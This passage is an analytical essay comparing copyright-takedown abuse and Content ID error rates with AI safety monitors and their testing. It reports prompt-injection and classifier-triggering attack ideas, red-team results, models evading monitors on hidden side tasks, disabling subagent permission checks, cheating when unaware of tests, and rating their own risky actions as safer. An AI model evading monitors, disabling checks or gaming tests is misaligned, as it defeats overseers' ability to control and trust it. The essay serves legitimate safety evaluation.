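Qurium's *Dark Ops Undercovered* traces one such notice to January 2020. Someone had cloned the Chilean outlet Ciper's 2017 investigation into banana production in Colombia and back-dated the clone. Another cloned site targeted a Chilean radio station's article that listed doctors involved in torture under Pinochet. Qurium discusses both cases in an investigation of Eliminalia, a Spanish reputation-management company. Lumen's *What’s Behind The Unusual DMCA Notices From “Crowdstrike”?* reports that leaked documents showed Eliminalia's clients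 included scammers and convicted criminals.

Researchers could find these campaigns because Google sends copies of the notices it receives to Lumen. Harvard Law School's *Shine On* describes a case in which someone took over a Colorado woman's abandoned blog, filled it with back-dated posts in Russian and used them against an investigative article about a businessman. Google restored 52,000 links after the Wall Street Journal shared its findings with the company. Similar campaigns continued. In August 2024, Lumen reported a coordinated and possibly automated campaign against articles about a Russian Olympian, according to the Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard research centre where Lumen began.

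Some senders cite an unrelated page as the original instead of creating a fake one. *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (Waugh, 2026) describes a June 2026 notice in the name of DRF Corporation, which claimed that a Press Gazette article criticising the marketing company Clickout Media was copied from a Reddit post. The post was about a different subject, but Google removed the article from its search results without telling Press Gazette, which learned of the removal from people in the search industry. It was the second such removal of a Press Gazette report on the company. Google restored both articles after a few days. Nobody has established who was behind the DRF notice, and the same name appears on more than 10,000 requests.

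Courtney Radsch, who studies media and digital governance, told Waugh that, according to research, 100 reviewers at Google handle more than a million requests a day. Without software, each reviewer would have less than three seconds per request in an eight-hour day. Software must therefore handle most requests, and a back-dated copy can fool software that only compares texts and dates. Google told Press Gazette that the vast majority of its removals come from senders with a record of valid requests. That may well be true, but other senders can still get a newspaper's article removed.

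### Music as a way to stop a recording

Radsch also mentioned reports that American police officers play popular songs during arrests. If a bystander films the arrest and posts it, a filter may detect the song and block the video. The officer doesn't have to lie about owning the song or send anyone a notice. The copyright claim may even be correct, since the video does contain a record label's song. The label doesn't know that the officer is using its rights.

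Nobody appears to have counted these incidents, and the tactic often fails. In 2021, a sheriff's deputy in Oakland, California, played Taylor Swift's "Blank Space" while activists filmed him, and told them they would not be able to post the video on YouTube. They did post it there, and it spread widely. Rights holders usually choose to earn money from a match, so a video like this will most likely stay on YouTube with advertisements. The tactic may still work on a platform that mutes or blocks matches, particularly during a live broadcast, when a dispute would come too late to help.

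### Why false notices rarely cost the sender anything

Section 512(f) of the DMCA lets victims of a false notice sue for damages, but they must show that the sender knew it was false, so even a careless mistake doesn't count. Plagiarism Today's *What Happens When AI Files Bad DMCA Takedowns*, written by a consultant who sends takedown notices for clients, reports that the voting-machine company Diebold had to pay $125,000 in 2004 for targeting students who had published its emails. Courts have since made such cases harder to win. According to EFF, successful suits are rare, and victims must prove how much they lost, while copyright owners can claim damages without such proof.

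Senders also swear, under penalty of perjury, that the owner has authorised them to act. Radsch told Waugh that, as far as she could tell, nobody had ever enforced the penalty in the cases she knew of involving journalists.

False notices are cheap to send. Waugh found freelancers offering takedowns for as little as €20 per request. Pedro Dias, who used to work on search quality at Google, told him that businesses may send 1,000 automated claims and be satisfied if ten succeed. At that rate, a sender paying €20 per notice would spend €2,000 for every page removed, which only someone with a lot at stake would accept. If automation cut the cost to one cent per notice, each removal would cost €1. A platform could therefore reject 99% of false notices and still be worth targeting.

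### One claimant on 81 claims

The court cases describe individual fraudsters but don't show how much of Content ID's ordinary error comes from abuse. Arnórsson and colleagues looked for signs of abuse in the 417 claims on classical recordings that nobody was entitled to claim. They reasoned that honest mistakes would be spread over many rights holders, and deliberate or negligent false claims concentrated among a few.

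Arnórsson and colleagues found that LatinAutorPerf appeared on 81 of the claims (19.4%), followed by Universal's publishing arm on 40. YouTube lists LatinAutorPerf as a publisher, so its claims were probably on compositions. If all of them were, it appeared on about two-thirds of the 122 composition claims in the sample.

The researchers say that LatinAutorPerf systematically claims rights to compositions it neither owns nor represents. They consider the pattern consistent with copyfraud, which means falsely claiming copyright in works that are in the public domain or belong to someone else. They also point to complaints from creators on Reddit. They do not report a reply from LatinAutorPerf.

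The evidence supports negligence better than deliberate abuse. The claimant appears to be affiliated with LatinAutor, an association of Latin American collecting societies, which license music for many composers and publishers. An organisation that manages a huge catalogue could produce many false claims from one badly matched batch of data. Crediting Haydn's music to Bartók looks more like a database error than a careful fraud, although a fraudster who expected nobody to check might be just as careless. The researchers could not see who had entered the data or why.

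The uploader loses the money whether a wrong claim is deliberate or mistaken. YouTube says it can disable Content ID access for copyright owners who repeatedly make erroneous claims, a rule that doesn't require proof of intent. But YouTube still has to find out which claims are wrong, and uploaders dispute very few of them.

### Who should have access?

YouTube says it restricts Content ID because of the damage an abuser could do with it. Only 7,626 companies and organisations have direct access, while more than four million users can use the Copyright Match Tool. That tool finds full copies of a creator's own videos but does not let the creator collect advertising money from them. The US Copyright Office put the number with access to Content ID at over 9,000 in 2020, so access has not widened since.

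The restriction leaves many honest musicians unprotected. YouTube treats a history of valid takedown requests as the main sign that an applicant needs Content ID, which favours companies that already have staff to send such requests. But opening the system to everyone would be dangerous, because a single fraudster can do serious harm, as MediaMuv did. If one in 1,000 of the four million people with the simpler tool were dishonest, giving them all Content ID would let in about 4,000 fraudsters.

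MediaMuv also got in despite the restriction, because YouTube's check on an intermediary protects uploaders only if the intermediary checks its own clients. Intermediaries that keep a share of the money they collect have a reason to accept new clients readily. Limiting direct membership therefore keeps out less abuse than one would expect from the figure of 7,626.

Arnórsson and colleagues suggest separating detection from remedies. Smaller rights holders could get broader access to tools that find and report their music, while YouTube would require stronger proof before letting anyone block a video, take it down or collect its income. A violinist could then find out who was using her recordings without gaining the power to take a stranger's advertising money. They also suggest regulating the intermediaries, such as by requiring audits.

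The proposal would have made MediaMuv's fraud harder, since finding 50,000 songs in other people's videos would earn nothing by itself. But the required proof would have to be hard to fake, because the pair had forged documents. The proposal would also do little about people like Brady as long as anyone can send a takedown notice through the web form. Checking ownership properly costs money, and the researchers leave open whether YouTube, rights holders or users should pay.

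### Could someone set off an AI monitor on purpose?

MediaMuv's fraud has no close counterpart in AI monitoring, because nobody collects royalties when a monitor flags an action. Sabotage and extortion are easier to imagine, though an attacker would need some influence over the monitor's rules, the examples it learns from or the material it reads.

The developer writes most of an AI monitor's rules and customers can add their own, so outsiders have the least influence over them. Abuse is more likely to come from someone with legitimate control, such as a manager who blocks agents from sending files to an auditor and calls it a data-protection rule. A developer can also benefit from its own rules, as critics suspected of Anthropic's hidden limits on using Claude Fable 5 to develop competing models.

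Outsiders may have more influence over the examples used to train a monitor. Developers retrain their classifiers partly on mistakes that users report, so a coordinated group could report correct flags as mistakes to make a monitor more lenient, or supply misleading examples to make it block something harmless. Checking reports before training on them would limit this, much as YouTube could limit false claims by checking who owns the work.

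Planted text is the closest parallel to the police officer's song, because the attacker puts the trigger into material that somebody else will use. Fable 5's misuse classifiers also scan search results, so a website owner who disliked AI agents could hide a passage about dangerous viruses on a page. An agent that read the page might then fall back to a weaker model. The user would have done nothing wrong and might not know which page caused the switch.

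Claude Code's action classifier is better protected against this trick because Anthropic removes web pages and file contents from the classifier's input, but the agent still reads them. Suppose a page contains hidden instructions to delete the user's files, and the agent tries to follow them. The classifier would be right to block each attempt, but repeated blocks would pause or end the session, so the attacker would stop the work without deleting anything.

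*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) measures a version of this attack, in which a short, harmless-looking piece of text makes a safeguard reject any request that contains it. About 30 characters could make Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, block more than 97% of users' requests. Further training a model on tampered examples also caused rejections.

The 97% was measured under conditions that favoured the attacker, who could study the safeguard's inner workings and insert text into the template a victim's software uses to build its requests. Commercial developers keep their classifiers private, and someone who can already alter a victim's software could do worse things than trigger refusals. Still, the experiment shows that a safeguard with a low false positive rate on ordinary requests can be vulnerable to someone who is trying to cause false positives.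 Anthropic measured the 0.4% rate for Claude Code on sessions by its own employees, who presumably weren't trying to cause them.

An attacker could also target a whole account instead of a single request. Many companies build chatbots on another developer's model, and a malicious visitor could send forbidden requests through a rival's chatbot, hoping the developer would ban the rival's account. If that worked, the attacker could demand payment to stop, as Brady did. A developer could prevent this by asking companies to label requests by visitor, so that it could block one visitor without shutting down the whole service.

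These attacks on accounts, training reports and web searches are hypothetical. There appears to be no public case of someone using an AI monitor's flags to extort money or get a competitor banned, and no published estimate of how often anyone tries. This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because they could go unnoticed. YouTube learned of Brady's scheme because his victims knew he had targeted them and said so publicly. An agent's user may see only a slow job or a weaker answer, and a developer that counts flags would record a successful attack as a correct flag.

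Planted text is less useful to an attacker if detecting it doesn't automatically stop the agent. When Claude Code's detector finds a suspicious web page, it warns the agent and lets the job continue, so an attacker who triggers the warning gains little. But a warning protects less than a block if the page's instructions do fool the agent, so this approach works best when another check can prevent serious harm.

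### When AI sends the report

False reports can burden the people who receive them even when no one is abusing the system. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases in which Claude had acted on real websites during tests and internal work without the company intending it to. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable" (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, 2026).

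This was not strategic abuse, because nobody had set out to mislead the police or waste their time. The tip seems to have done little damage, since it was marked as spam. But a false tip causes a detective the same problem whether a malicious person or a confused AI model wrote it, and a single AI agent could send thousands of false tips. A police force that filtered tips more aggressively in response would risk discarding a real witness's message.

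Plagiarism Today describes Tracer, a company whose AI assistant, Flora, looks for possible copyright infringements, gathers evidence and recommends what to do. Tracer says that people approve every action. Plagiarism Today expects companies to stop requiring this approval as the volume grows, and suspects that some AI systems already send notices without human review. If such a notice is wrong, the person who signed it can plausibly say that they set the system up carefully and didn't know the notice was wrong, which is usually enough to defeat a claim under section 512(f).

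An AI monitor that reported suspected crimes to the police, or suspicious users to other companies, would create the same problem. The developer would save itself work by reporting every flag, and the recipient would have to sort true reports from false ones with less information than the developer had.

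## Who checks the monitor's error rate?

Anthropic built Claude Code's action classifier, measured its error rates and decided which figures to publish. YouTube has similar control over what the public knows about Content ID. Anyone who doubts a company's figures needs a way to check them, and copyright enforcement lacked one for a long time.

### How outsiders came to measure Content ID

YouTube launched Content ID in 2007 but did not publish its first copyright transparency report until December 2021. The report covered 722 million claims from the first half of that year.

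Before then, researchers could study only what was visible from outside. Gray and Suzor (2020) started with a random sample of 76.7 million YouTube videos and trained a classifier to pick out categories such as full films, sports and video games. They then checked about 13 million videos to see which had disappeared and what reason YouTube gave. The most common reason was removal by the uploader, followed by closed accounts and then Content ID blocks.

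This study was the first large-scale measurement of how often Content ID removes videos, but it couldn't show how often the removals were right. It also left out most Content ID claims, because they only redirect advertising money and leave the video up.

Both sides of the argument about filters could cite the transparency report. Three days after its release, Paul Keller of the Institute for Information Law welcomed YouTube's figures as long-awaited evidence in a Kluwer Copyright Blog post subtitled "Overblocking is real". Six weeks later, another post on the blog, *YouTube's first Copyright Transparency Report 2021* (2022), observed that a dispute rate of 0.5% contrasted with the main criticism of filters, that they block too much.

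The figures couldn't settle the argument. Let *w* be the share of claims that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong claims that uploaders dispute, and *b* the share of correct claims that they dispute. Then

dispute rate = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*

YouTube publishes the dispute rate, but nobody knows any of the three quantities on the right. Suppose for simplicity that uploaders never dispute a correct claim. A dispute rate of 0.5% could then mean that 0.5% of claims are wrong and uploaders dispute all of them, or that 20% are wrong and uploaders dispute only one in 40. The results of disputes aren't a reliable way to tell which is true, because the claimant usually decides them. Disputes also can't be used to count misses, because uploaders can only dispute claims that were made.

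Test uploads avoid these problems because researchers know the right answer in advance and don't depend on anyone complaining. Arnórsson and colleagues began theirs in late 2023, 16 years after Content ID's launch.

YouTube could have published more from its own checks. Its report for the first half of 2022 (YouTube, 2022) estimated how often people abused its web form and other removal tools, but gave no such rate for Content ID. YouTube also didn't disclose how many faulty reference files its staff had removed, although it warned that a single faulty file could affect thousands of videos. In one case, a news channel supplied NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover as a reference file. Content ID then made claims against other channels that had used the footage, including NASA's own.

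### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest platforms to report on their automated moderation at least once a year, including indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. The act counts taking away a user's income from a post as moderation, so its definition seems to cover many Content ID claims.

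However, the act does not define an error rate, and the rate depends heavily on how it is calculated. If a platform counted only the decisions it reversed after a complaint, it would miss every wrongful flag that nobody contested. By that method, Content ID's error rate for 2025 would be about 0.3%. The rate for videos YouTube removed in the second quarter of 2020, when software was making many decisions without human review, would be 1.4%.

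A platform could measure its error rate better by having people recheck a random sample of its automated decisions. The sample would have to include unflagged items, because checking only flagged ones would measure precision but not how many infringements the software missed. The reviewers would also need better information than the software had, since someone who trusted YouTube's ownership database would approve a claim that credits Haydn's music to Bartók.

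The act also provides some outside scrutiny. Each year, very large platforms must assess the risks their services pose, including to freedom of expression, and pay for an independent audit of their compliance with the act. An auditor can ask how a platform calculated its error rate, but the audit doesn't have to include new tests of the software.

Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request unpublished data from these platforms to study such risks. A national regulator decides on each request, and a platform can ask for changes if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Germany's 2021 copyright law also lets researchers ask for data on how platforms detect and block material. With such data, researchers could tell whether Content ID missed a song because it failed to recognise it or because nobody had registered it, which they cannot learn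 from test uploads.

The Digital Services Act covers material that people store or share through online services. A command that an agent runs on its user's computer is not such material, so the act does not appear to require Anthropic to publish an error rate for Claude Code.

### Outside tests of Claude Code's monitor

Anthropic has nevertheless let outsiders test the classifier. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, took records of real coding sessions and inserted synthetic attacks, including attempts to leak data. It then gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that the classifier had missed, with advice on improving the classifier. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings.

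Apollo then retested the classifier on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. This was a harder test, because a developer that knows the test cases can fix those without fixing similar ones. On the hidden set, the classifier caught about half the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

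Anthropic does not give the hidden set's miss rate separately. If that rate also began at 12%, catching half of the missed attacks would have cut it to 6%, and missing 2% of the 88% previously caught would have added about 1.8 points. The result would be close to 8%, so the improvement probably wasn't limited to attacks Anthropic had studied.

The 7% miss rate comes from attacks Apollo designed to find weaknesses, not from ordinary use. Anthropic describes these attacks as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. An agent that misunderstands a vague request may be easier or harder to catch. Anthropic doesn't report whether the changes led to more false alarms.

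Anthropic commissioned the other test, on prompt injection, from a company called Trajectory Labs. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that it kept from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. A successful attack could have led to financial fraud or the theft of private data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

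The true success rate can be above zero even if a test records no successes. If each attempt had an independent chance *r* of success, the probability of seeing no successes in 720 attempts would be (1 − *r*)^720. That falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.4%, so the result is compatible with rates below that. But ten runs of one scenario aren't independent, because an agent that resists a trick once will probably resist it again. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the limit rises to about 4%.

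The test also provides little evidence of what the monitor contributed, because the models resisted almost every attack by themselves and left it hardly anything to stop. Without auto mode or any other extra safeguard, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, which is two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models.

The test provides better evidence for a competitor's monitor, OpenAI's Auto-review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, ran with full access, and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review switched on, so Auto-review seems to have prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The comparison between the companies is less reliable because Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, left out the safeguards in each company's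 own browser extension, and tested a version of Auto-review that OpenAI has since replaced.

Both tests are more independent than a developer's own tests, because Anthropic could not tune its classifier to the hidden cases. But Anthropic chose the testers and published the results in the article that announced auto mode as the default, so a disappointing result might have received less publicity.

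### How much can 52 cases show?

Anthropic's most relevant figure for ordinary work is the 17% miss rate on real cases of overstepping, which corresponds to nine misses in 52. Another 52 cases of the same kind would probably have produced a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval shows how much of this variation to expect. It contains the true rates that would make the observed result reasonably unsurprising, and a method that produces such intervals captures the true rate about 95% of the time. One common version, the Wilson interval, includes every rate *p* for which

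|9/52 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/52)

This gives a range of about 9% to 30%, so the classifier might miss from about 90 to almost 300 out of 1,000 dangerous actions. The table applies the same method to other results.

| Test | Errors | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, real overstepping missed | 9 of 52 | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Claude Code, artificial data leaks missed | 57 of 1,000 | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |
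| Claude Code, safe actions blocked | about 40 of 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Content ID, exempt classical recordings flagged | 359 of 790 | 45% | 42% to 49% |

Anthropic can measure the false alarm rate precisely, since its employees produce many safe actions every day. Real dangerous actions are scarce, so the miss rate is much less certain, even though a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm. To estimate a miss rate of around 17% to within three percentage points, Anthropic would need about 610 dangerous cases, almost 12 times as many as it had. Synthetic cases are quicker to collect, but they may not resemble real ones.

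The interval accounts only for chance, and the 52 cases may be unrepresentative in other ways. People had refused or flagged all of them, so the sample excludes any overstepping that nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to miss those cases too, its true miss rate is higher than 17%.

### What can an outsider test without permission?

Anyone with a YouTube account can upload a lawful recording and see whether it gets a copyright claim. Arnórsson and colleagues needed YouTube's help only to run this test thousands of times.

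Outsiders can run similar tests on AI monitors in public products, as Adiniaev and colleagues did by asking Fable 5 health questions. False alarms are the easier errors to measure this way, because researchers can write plainly harmless requests.

Misses are harder to measure. To test an action classifier, a researcher needs an agent to attempt something dangerous, but a well-behaved agent will often refuse before the classifier has anything to judge. Apollo avoided this problem by inserting attacks into existing sessions. Someone without Anthropic's cooperation would have to trick the agent into attempting the action, and would then be testing the agent and its monitor together. Testing a misuse classifier for misses means sending it dangerous requests, which could get the researcher's account banned.

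The right answer can also be harder to establish than in the Content ID audit. Researchers can look up when Haydn died, but whether an agent may delete a folder depends on what the particular user wanted. Yang and colleagues solved this by writing down the permissions for each task in advance, but this meant using invented tasks.

Outsiders cannot test the monitors that AI companies use on their internal agents unless the companies give them access. Those monitors may matter most, since an internal agent could sabotage the company's safety research.

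### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a research organisation that evaluates risks from advanced AI, has examined some of this internal work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from agents working inside AI companies, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

A later review concerned a single company, Anthropic. The public, redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues there that its models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent much of the possible harm.

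Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on trust in the safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

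Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the monitors work well. A model that isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe poses little risk even with a poor monitor, but this reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

METR had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one. Because of those examples, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version therefore know that it makes the monitoring look better than it is, but they cannot tell by how much.

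The review was fairly light. METR based it solely on Anthropic's report and did not measure the monitors' error rates itself. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it but did neither, and METR reported that its conclusions did not change during publication.

Outside testers also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a three-week exercise (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

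### Access and secrecy

Anthropic has since given METR more access. Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) reported that METR's researchers would be able to use internal systems much as employees do. In November 2026, METR published two pieces of work based on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

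The deeper access came with more secrecy. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. The public got a better-informed judgement than in the earlier review, but had less chance to check it. A close study of a monitor could easily have the same result.

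Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would see a safety reason for this as well as a commercial one. But both reasons would justify the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell which one led Anthropic to make a particular redaction.

Security gives a company another reason to keep quiet, because a detailed list of a monitor's misses shows people how to evade it. YouTube has published pictures of common disguises for copied videos, such as mirrored images and shifted colours, but announcing which ones work would be foolish. Future AI models might also learn about a monitor's weaknesses if the details appeared in their training data. Some secrecy even makes tests more trustworthy. If Apollo had published its hidden attacks before the retest, Anthropic could have tuned the classifier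 to them.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, nevertheless argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks rival companies need enough detail to copy each other's safety methods, and that they learn about these methods mainly from public reports. In Cotra's view, publication also brings in scientists who gain less from faster development than company employees do, and it lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable and notes that METR did not share its prompts or code from an earlier investigation.

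These arguments leave good reasons to withhold the cases a monitor missed, but much weaker reasons to withhold the number it missed, the total number of cases and where the cases came from. An attacker who reads that Claude Code's classifier missed nine of 52 cases still doesn't know which commands would get through.

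## Where does the comparison fail?

Content ID and AI monitors differ in at least six relevant ways. Some differences weaken a lesson from copyright enforcement, but others make it more pressing.

### An AI monitor has no reference copy

Unlike Content ID, an AI monitor has to judge conduct without a stored file to compare it with, so Content ID's error rates don't predict how often AI monitors will recognise danger.

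The lesson that automated filters can't judge context applies less strongly to AI monitors. Fingerprint matching can't show whether a video is a parody, but a language model used as a monitor can read a user's request and apply a written rule to a command that the rule's author never thought of. However, the model can only consider the context it receives.

However, an AI monitor's mistakes are harder to fix than Content ID's. A mistaken flag from an AI monitor doesn't come from a faulty reference file that someone could delete, and rewording a rule to fix one error may cause others. Repeated testing on examples with known answers is therefore more important for AI monitors than for Content ID.

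### Some misses are permanent

If Content ID misses a song, the label can claim the video a month later and lose only that month's income. Some misses by an AI monitor are equally mild, but others are far worse. On Anthropic's 0-to-10 scale for harm in real Claude Code sessions, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

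Some AI actions could do permanent harm, and for those the copyright argument against over-blocking is weaker, because more false alarms are justified when a miss would do more damage. In its August risk report, Anthropic argues separately about reversible and irreversible threats, and also distinguishes monitoring after the fact from blocking. Someone who reviews yesterday's transcripts can restore a deleted file but can't take back a leak. Copyright enforcement also has a few cases of irreversible harm, such as a pirated copy posted during a film's first showing.

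A simple miss rate is also less informative for an AI monitor than for a copyright filter. Suppose one monitor misses 100 actions that cost $100 each, and another misses a single action that costs $1 million. The second allows 100 times as much damage, but it would score better in an audit that counted every miss equally, as the Content ID audit reasonably did with songs.

### Thousands of copies can share one weakness

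Uploaders mostly act independently. If 1,000 of them each have a 1% chance of trying a new trick on a given day, the platform will see about ten attempts on a typical day. Now suppose 1,000 copies of an AI model share a weakness, and each day there is a 1% chance that some event triggers it in all of them. The average is still ten failures a day, but they arrive 1,000 at a time. An operator who watched for 30 days would have about a 74% chance of seeing none.

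Real copies don't fail in perfect unison, but they come fairly close. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had AI agents forecast the answers to 50 questions. The errors of agents built on the same model had an average correlation, ρ, of 0.68. The number of independent forecasters that *N* such agents are worth is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

so ten agents were worth about 1.4. A market of ten got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than the 70.2% of a single agent working alone. Forecasting isn't evasion, but if a workaround succeeds for one copy, it will probably succeed for many others. The copyright lesson about adaptation is therefore stronger for AI. YouTube creators had to pass their theories around in videos, and many of the theories were wrong.

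Copies can also give each other work. When a Claude Code agent hands part of a job to a second agent, the first agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised to a classifier that sees only the second agent. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the first agent hands out the work and when the results come back. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 launched such agents with their permission checks turned off.

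A developer that finds a weakness shared by all copies of an AI model can correct every copy at once. YouTube can't do that with its uploaders, so a known problem doesn't have to last as long in AI monitoring as it has in copyright enforcement.

### A developer can test, inspect and retrain the model

YouTube can't choose how its uploaders behave, but an AI developer can instruct its model to misbehave and check whether the monitor notices. In one such test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 ordinary work on a Linux machine and told it to also complete a harmful side task, such as leaking a login credential, without raising suspicion from a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8. The model succeeded in about 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13% with it. Anthropic had searched for the instructions that made the model stealthiest, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a prediction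 of how often the model would evade the monitor in practice.

A developer can also look inside the model. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic searched the model's internal activity for patterns associated with deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concepts. One search found a task that involved deleting files but, because of a bug, gave the model no tool to do it. The model emptied the files instead, and a pattern associated with guilt became active while it considered doing so. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that these searches revealed. YouTube has no comparable way to find out whether an uploader knows a song belongs to someone else.

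The developer can even train the model to report itself. *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* tested this in 15 environments unlike those used in training. Self-reporting left fewer successful attacks undetected than separate monitors of similar capability.

These powers weaken the lesson that filters and evaders are stuck in a permanent contest, although training can also teach a model to hide what it does. The powers also depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use. Content ID processed the researchers' blank videos like any other upload, but recent AI models often recognise a test. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's tools linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic said little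 about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

In a small experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line to tell it that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 cheated almost as often with the line (53%) as without it (57%). This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, test cases will be less reliable for AI models than they were for Content ID. That could include the monitors, since they are usually AI models too.

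### The agent doesn't bear the cost of a block

A wrongful copyright block can deprive a creator of income or an audience. When an AI agent is wrongly blocked, it usually tries again, and its user gets delayed or worse work. The harm to speech and livelihoods that made copyright errors serious is therefore mostly irrelevant to action classifiers, but it still matters for misuse classifiers, which block people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the company chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while it works on reducing false positives. Until it succeeds, some users will have harmless requests blocked.

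Musicians' complaints helped draw outside attention to Content ID's mistakes, but an AI agent's user may never learn of a false alarm. The lesson from copyright enforcement that few complaints don't mean few errors therefore applies even more strongly to AI monitoring.

### Do models go easy on themselves?

Content ID's software isn't related to the people it checks, whereas Claude Code's classifier is a Claude model judging a Claude agent. The closest parallel in copyright enforcement is a record label deciding a dispute over its own claim. If AI models similarly favour their own work, the lesson about independent review becomes much stronger.

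Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one test, a model wrote a software patch and then rated it in the same response, in answer to a follow-up question, or in a new conversation where the patch was presented as the user's. The patch was the same each time, so its quality couldn't explain any difference in ratings.

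The researchers ran each patch's tests to find out whether it worked, then calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. The AUROC was 0.99 for ratings given in a new conversation, 0.92 after a follow-up question and 0.89 in the same response. The chance of ranking a pair wrongly therefore rose from about 1% to 8% or 11%. The AUROC fell mainly because failing patches got inflated ratings.

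In another test, the researchers planted comments in the code that led models to write insecure patches. In one version, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as their own earlier work. In a test where models handled a company's email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 just after leaking it. Extreme reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the study, found that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after being made to click it.

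Simply telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference to its rating, usually less than half a point out of ten. The leniency appeared when the patch was in the model's own part of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually written the patch. It often vanished when models rated patches by other models. Developers often evaluate monitors on a fixed set of examples that another model produced, so the monitor would look better in these tests than it is.

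Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and models that have since been replaced, so we don't know how large the effect would be in a long session with a current agent. Moving the action into a new conversation helped, while giving the model more room to reason didn't consistently help. Claude Code's classifier already works roughly like a new conversation, since it is a separate model that isn't given the agent's commentary.

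In one of its own tests, Anthropic had Claude models grade records of an agent's work, some of which included unacceptable actions, and told them that either Claude or another company's model had produced each record. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism towards Claude, but for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 it was under 0.2 points out of ten. In September, Anthropic found a clear bias of only 0.1 points in Mythos 5.1. These small numbers don't show how lenient Claude is towards something it has just done, because both tests relied on telling the grader who had produced the work, a cue that had little effect in Khullar and colleagues' study. In the earlier test, the grader also hadn't written any of the records.

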